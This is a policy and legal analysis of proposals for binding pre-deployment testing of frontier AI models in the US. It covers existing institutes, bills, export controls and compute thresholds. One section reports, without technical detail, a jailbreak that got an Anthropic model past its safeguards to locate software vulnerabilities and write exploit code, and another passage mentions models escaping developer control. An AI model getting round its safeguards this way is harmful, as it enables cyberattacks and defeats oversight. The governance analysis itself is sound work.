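# Legal design requirements for binding pre-deployment AI testing

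## From voluntary testing to a release gate

Pre-deployment AI testing examines a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Testers give the model tasks related to serious dangers, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting the production of a pathogen, and measure how far it gets. Testing focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. The United States and the United Kingdom each run a government institute for this work. Both test by agreement with developers, and neither can hold back a release.

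A release gate would make the testing binding. It is a legal rule that prohibits releasing a model until a required test, review or decision has taken place or its time limit has passed. Comparable rules have long governed new drugs, aircraft designs and large mergers. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute creates a release gate for AI models. Several bills would, and they differ most on who decides and what happens when the time limit passes.

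### Testing by agreement

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, criticizing regulation as it did so, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work of evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks stayed much the same. MeriTalk reports that the institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026.

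*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's announcement of those agreements, reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which matters because a refusal gives testers little evidence of what the model could do once someone gets around it. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

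All of this depends on developers' consent. CAISI has no formal authorization from Congress, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The June 2026 House discussion draft that FedScoop describes would give it that authorization, along with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. That would secure the institute's existence and budget, but a statute could easily do so without requiring anyone to submit a model for testing. For now, developers have no obligations to CAISI unless they sign an agreement, and those that sign still decide when to release their models.

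Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies agreeing to give it early access to models. No Act of Parliament empowers it to demand a model or to order a delay. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it in February 2025, and keeps it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### Executive Order 14409

The nearest thing to a federal rule on early access is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers testing. It instructs a group of agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, then determines which models count as "covered frontier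 models". Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

The access lasts "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Thirty days is the maximum, so two days of access would also satisfy the order's wording. The period is counted back from the planned release to selected early users, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the general public may get the model much later. News and law-firm summaries tend to omit both points by shortening the phrase to thirty days before release. A draft that the President declined to sign in May had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware.

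Section 3(c) rules out the reading that developers feared by providing that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only stops agencies from deriving a licensing power from section 3. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws, and section 3(c) cannot bind Congress. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* recounts that, ten days after the signing, export-control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models until the end of June.

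The contents of the voluntary framework are still largely unknown. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Five weeks later the document remained unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already warned that major developers might decline to take part in such a scheme, that the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. Making testing mandatory would solve only the first problem, because a statute could also cover too few models or allow too little time for review.

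### Five levels of legal force

"Mandatory testing" is too loose a phrase to compare bills with. A law can compel a developer to do quite different things before release, and five levels are worth keeping apart:

- Notice: the developer must inform the government about a model before releasing it. Example: a duty to enter each frontier model in a public registry.
- Compulsory access: the developer must hand the model over for testing, but release does not depend on the result. Example: a duty to give the NSA the model 21 days before launch.
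- Compulsory evaluation: an assessment must actually take place, though a poor result does not by itself bar release. Example: a duty on the largest developers to retain a licensed auditor.
- Release subject to conditions: the developer may release the model only with the safeguards that the reviewer prescribes. Example: a ban on deployment until the developer has carried out the NSA's recommendations.
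- Release only after approval: the model stays off the market until the deciding authority says yes. Example: the US rule for new drugs, which no company may sell before the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

The first two examples come from the Secure AI Act, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), describe the result as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. That seems right, though the 21 days work as a waiting period, so a developer cannot lawfully launch a model the day after handing it over. The government gives the developer guidance based on what it learns during that time, but the developer is free to ignore it.

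Some bills also contain an emergency power, which is separate from the scale that runs from voluntary testing to a release gate. The main example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Until the Secretary acts, the developer can lawfully release the model without permission. A slow or understaffed government therefore delays release under a gate but allows it under an emergency power. Much of the disagreement over these bills is about which of those two errors is more acceptable.

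### Where the licensing idea came from

Licensing entered the American debate in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They began from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can emerge without warning, developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and capabilities spread quickly once a model is out. They concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that government needed safety standards, visibility into what developers were building, and a way to enforce compliance. For enforcement, they discussed licensing and ordinary supervision with penalties. They also acknowledged what are still the two standard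 objections, that regulating too early could hamper innovation and that incumbents might capture the regulator.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. It proposed that an independent oversight body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The licence would require pre-deployment testing, among other terms. A Senate bill the following year, S.5616, took up part of the idea with an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, according to the bill's table of contents. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

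In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is less demanding than their earlier licensing proposal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers of the largest models must take part in before they may deploy. The Department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. Licensing requires the government to know what counts as safe enough, whereas the 2025 bill postpones that question and has the government collect evidence first.

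### The proposals in December 2026

Most of the 2026 bills also stop short of requiring approval before release. The strongest is the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government failed to finish its review in time.

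Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Private evaluators would assess the developer periodically, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In the same article, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic told Bloomberg that the draft follows the Advanced AI Framework it has promoted since June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

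| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | Level of force | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Compulsory evaluation; no deployment without taking part | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | July 2026 | Compulsory evaluation of the largest developers by private auditors; emergency power | Pending in the House; 11 co-sponsors by mid-November |
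| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | Sen. Warner (D) | July 2026 | Notice and compulsory access | Pending in the Senate |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Anthropic | June 2026; draft reported in October | Compulsory evaluation by private evaluators; suspension by court order | Company draft, shown to lawmakers |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Reported October 2026 | Described as a bill on catastrophic risks | Draft |
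| American AI Security Act | Reps. Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | 10 November 2026 | Release subject to conditions | Before two House committees |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan (D) | Reported November 2026 | As the July bill, with added audit and disclosure duties | In drafting |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer plan | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | November 2026 | To be settled in bill text | Outline |

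Other proposals include OpenAI's policy blueprint and a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Some AI companies favour a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and King & Spalding cite reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

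The congressional election of 3 November changed the prospects of nearly everything in the table. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Warner may now chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). That would help a bill built around the NSA. John Thune, who worked on the Senate draft as majority leader, loses that post in January.

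Trahan has the most room to change course. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The July version would override state laws on the same subjects, while the new one would override only those that are less strict. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement.

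A release gate is still unlikely soon. Every pending bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The outgoing members have limited interest in AI legislation and are focusing it on chip exports. In the new Congress, Democrats will still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and fall far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A binding gate therefore needs Republican votes, and probably the signature of a President whose own order disclaims preclearance.

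The US administration still relies on agreements with companies. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January.

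## Existing powers and what a statute must add

The administration relies on agreements partly because no existing law clearly allows it to do more. A US president can direct federal agencies but cannot give them powers Congress has not granted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor an Act of Congress authorized it. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, but an order imposing one would have needed authority from a statute.

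Without new law, the President can choose which AI products agencies buy, offer developers testing, and share classified information about threats. These powers give him influence, but they do not make it illegal to release an untested model. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill recorded testimony from September 2023 that the government might lack authority to respond to the security risks of frontier models.

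### Ball and Frazier's argument

In May, while the White House was still considering mandatory review, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked in *Kicking the Tires* for a statute that could support it. Dean Ball had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. Of the three laws they shortlisted, they quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency, and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject such stretched readings. They spent longer on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards military needs, and concluded that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of it.

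The text of the Defense Production Act offers little support for a power to hold back a model's release. Title I lets the President make companies accept defence contracts and fill them first. That might get the government early use of a model, but it would not stop the developer from serving everyone else. The Title I power to allocate materials and services comes closest to a hold on release. However, the President can use it to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and a model that can serve millions of people at once is hard to describe as scarce. Title III covers loans, grants and other incentives for production.

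Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows the government to gather information from industry. President Biden relied on the Act in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Even on a generous reading, the power to collect test results does not allow the government to stop a release.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considered using the Act for nearly the opposite purpose. He warned Anthropic that he might invoke it to make the company supply its Claude models to the military without usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress wrote the Act to get companies to supply more, so it is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market.

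Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative in which developers would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could draw on an existing response fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree, since none would want to explain why a model that skipped testing was then used in an attack. The plan needs no new law, but it gives the government no recourse if a developer refuses. Their shortlist also left out export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later.

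### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against use in hacking and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

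At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not US permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The restriction took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

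The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

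The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 alone achieved very little. But the claim comes from the restricted company, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check it.

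Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter: the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

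Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

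Lutnick publicly attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the diversion risks, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter to Anthropic also listed the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic fell short. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

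Something similar but milder happened to OpenAI, which initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The request came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so it would have been hard to refuse.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tells a single company it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls a restriction covering every foreign national in the world unprecedented.

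The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Both grounds face the same difficulty, because someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never the model. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. The user never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential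 access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests its members did not think the bureau already had that power.

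Commerce has some arguments. Rozenshtein considers the weights a natural fit for export control, so the bureau could plausibly restrict the foreign employees who handle them. He also suggests that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop, say, software for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers. The Harvard piece responds that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

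Commerce probably exceeded its authority, at least for ordinary users, but no court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Even if the directive was lawful, export control is an odd way to regulate model releases. It depends on users' nationality, so a developer that could verify nationality could have kept serving all Americans, including criminals. Ball and Frazier were still right that no statute clearly supports mandatory vetting. But a letter of doubtful legality kept a commercial model offline for more than two weeks, and the dispute ended before a judge could rule.

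### What the directive lacked

Six days after the letter, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria he had applied, whether he had held other models to the same standard, what evidence he had, and who would decide when access could resume. A well-drafted release gate would settle most of these questions in advance.

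No developer could have known in advance what kind of jailbreak would lead to a ban. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule against all of them would keep every frontier model off the market. A workable rule has to grade jailbreaks, and Anthropic has proposed scoring each one by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A regulator might choose different measures but would need to publish them before acting on them.

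The directive also singled out one company, and Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no comparable order. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but nobody outside the government can tell without a written record. Sexton adds that Amazon took its findings to officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Fable 5 had therefore been through government testing, but this gave Anthropic no legal protection when other officials became worried.

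Finally, the restriction applied "until further notice". In an emergency, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead require the Secretary of Commerce to identify the dangerous conduct and state what would end the restriction. Provisional orders would lapse after 45 days at most and final ones after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary. Under those rules Lutnick could still have acted quickly in June, but he would have had to put the reasons for a lasting restriction in writing.

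### Writing a delegation that survives review

A new statute avoids the argument over exports only if Congress drafts it clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its Clean Air Act power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it push the country's electricity supply away from coal. The Supreme Court disagreed under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it. A power to decide which frontier models Americans may use would surely qualify. Commerce could reply that the doctrine does not belong in national security cases, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued, but Congress can avoid that dispute by authorizing the power clearly. The statute should prohibit deployment of a covered model before review,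 name the authority that can extend or lift the prohibition, and say whether the rule covers internal deployment.

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Before that, under the 1984 *Chevron* precedent, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading. The change is a particular problem for AI law because terms such as "frontier model" or "substantial modification" may need new definitions every year. Congress can still assign that work to an agency, but it has to do so expressly. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds by regulation, to reach developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. A court reviewing such a regulation would decide whether the Under Secretary had stayed within that authority,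 instead of choosing its own definition of a frontier model.

The Constitution also requires a statute to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that dates from 1928. The test is easy to meet: the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only in 1935, and has upheld instructions as loose as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest". A statute that blocked models posing "unacceptable risk" might well meet this test, but it would still be poorly drafted. Such a vague phrase gives a developer little to rely on when challenging a decision, and gives the deciding authority plenty of room to treat friends and critics differently.

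### Who should decide

Commerce is the obvious candidate because its CAISI already tests models and the department has staff experienced in licensing sensitive technology. But the decision would rest with a member of the President's cabinet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing a final emergency order but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Sexton warns that giving an executive department direct control over releases invites White House interference of the kind he sees in the Fable case. He also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing, so a Commerce approval requirement without new funding could delay releases for lack of staff.

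The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than CAISI and can use classified intelligence that CAISI may lack. Both Warner's bill and the Gottheimer and Lawler bill rely on the NSA. Its weaknesses as a deciding authority are that its expertise does not extend far into biology and that it has its own uses for the models it would be judging. Anthropic engineers reportedly help it use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The NSA also belongs to the Defense Department, whose secretary spent much of 2026 in open conflict with Anthropic.

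An independent board whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms would reduce the White House's influence over each decision. Congress has often chosen this form for regulators, but it may offer less protection now. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not shield an agency's single director from dismissal by the President, and later disputes have cast doubt on the same protection for members of multi-member boards. A new board would also need time to hire people who understand frontier models, and it would compete for them with CAISI and the developers.

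Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., would make the decision, according to CNA. This is the strongest protection against political pressure, because judges have secure tenure and must give reasons. But a court hears only the cases that someone brings and has no laboratory for testing models, so it could stop an occasional dangerous model but not review every covered model before release.

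An agency has to make the first decision in routine pre-release reviews, and Commerce looks like the least bad choice if CAISI receives enough money and the NSA contributes its findings on cyber risk. A court is better suited to emergency suspensions, because they are rare and a wrong decision can cost a company billions. Using private auditors does not remove the need to choose who decides. Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act requires neither the auditor nor the government to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked.

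### The danger of political use

Critics of a release power worry that a president would use it to punish companies he dislikes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June export letter a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. The administration's treatment of Anthropic gave reason for suspicion. In February, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. He later publicly celebrated the export letter.

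On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the February measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and that the government had denied the company a fair process beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures had been taken. The ruling did not concern the export letter, and Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight it. Relief was also slow. In April another court had refused to suspend the label, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

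Supporters of a gate can reply with Sexton's argument that the government already blocks models under laws with few limits written for that purpose. The June episode supports his argument, but it does not fully answer the critics, because a clear statute would also remove Anthropic's best defence in June, which was that Commerce lacked the power to act at all. Whether a statute makes abuse less likely therefore depends on the limits written into it.

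One such limit is a fixed set of grounds for suspension. Anthropic's draft would allow a suspension only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures and a somewhat longer list of causes. An official could still exaggerate a risk to reach these thresholds, but could not suspend a model because its developer had insulted the President or refused a military contract.

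An equal-treatment clause would address the comparison with GPT-5.5. The deciding authority would have to run the same tests on models of similar capability and explain in writing any difference in outcome. A restricted developer could then cite an unrestricted rival with the same results. However, an authority that discovers a new danger in one model might have to delay action until it had tested the others. Congress could allow a short emergency restriction during those tests.

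A gate also needs to be the only way to stop a release, or officials will bypass it. Anthropic's draft would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency power the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Neither limit would clearly have prevented the June letter, which came from Commerce itself and cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. To close that route, Congress would have to state how the new law interacts with the Export Control Reform Act. It could, for instance, leave exports of model weights under export control and move decisions about remote access to the gate.

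### Preemption and timing

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. AI companies want it so that they can follow one set of rules instead of fifty. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed the clause at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

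Preemption of state law can take effect the day a president signs a bill, but a federal release gate needs regulations, staff, tests and secure facilities before regulators can examine any models. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days just to write the rules for licensing auditors, who would then have to apply, obtain licences and find clients. If state duties ended at signing, developers could spend a year or more with neither those duties nor the federal gate in force. A lawsuit could make this worse, because a judge might suspend the gate but leave the preemption clause in place.

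Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), twenty organisations asked Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go further. Trahan's reworked bill moves in that direction by overriding only weaker state laws. That would largely solve the timing problem, though companies would still face several sets of rules.

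If Congress insists on fuller preemption, it can keep state duties in force until the deciding authority has issued its rules and completed its first reviews. Those duties would revive if a court suspended the pre-deployment gate. Companies that want a single national standard would then have a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget.

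## Which models and which events trigger the test

A statute that requires review before release must specify which models need review and which actions must wait for it. Developers need to know both well before launch so that they have time to submit the model. Most bills therefore start from the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can work out before the model exists.

### Counting the computation

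Compute thresholds count FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. The figure is a running total, which makes it different from a chip's speed in operations per second. For language models, engineers usually estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

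Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 2×10¹¹ parameters × 1.5×10¹³ tokens). That is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and well below one of 10²⁶, and existing laws and proposals use both.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is an exception. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and allows neither rebuttal nor designation, so the example model falls outside the law however dangerous it is. Anthropic (2026) proposes 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for developers above a certain size.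 None of the three would delay a release until a government review, but a law that did would need the same kind of threshold.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Size of developer | Who can move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the full duties | State legislature |
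| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | No test | Congress, by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; higher figures for assessment by licensed auditors | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | To be settled; an agency would review the criteria at least annually |

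A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover many more models than one of 10²⁶. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. None of the three was from Anthropic, although its Mythos model had by then alarmed the White House. The list is probably incomplete, because Epoch has to estimate most of these figures from outside the companies. A regulator would need the developers' own records, and a statute should require developers to keep them.

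Legislators also need to write the compute threshold carefully. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The drafters presumably meant 10²⁶.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1×10²⁵ in two years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will take about 2.8×10²⁴, and a developer could match today's frontier models without reaching even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

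Researchers do not know precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.8 times, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) placed many different benchmarks on one scale and found faster gains, though broadly consistent with earlier work. Under the 2024 range, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could fall to between 3.6×10²⁴ and about 3×10²⁵ operations after two years.

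A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and those models may by then be ordinary and well understood. A regulator therefore needs the power to raise the threshold to exclude models that have proved harmless and lower it to cover small models that have become dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act allows the compute threshold to be raised but not lowered. The Under Secretary must take account of efficiency gains, but those gains are mainly a reason to lower the threshold. A reasonable argument for the restriction is that it stops an agency from extending its own reach to small companies. But it also means that only Congress can respond when dangerous capabilities come to require less compute.

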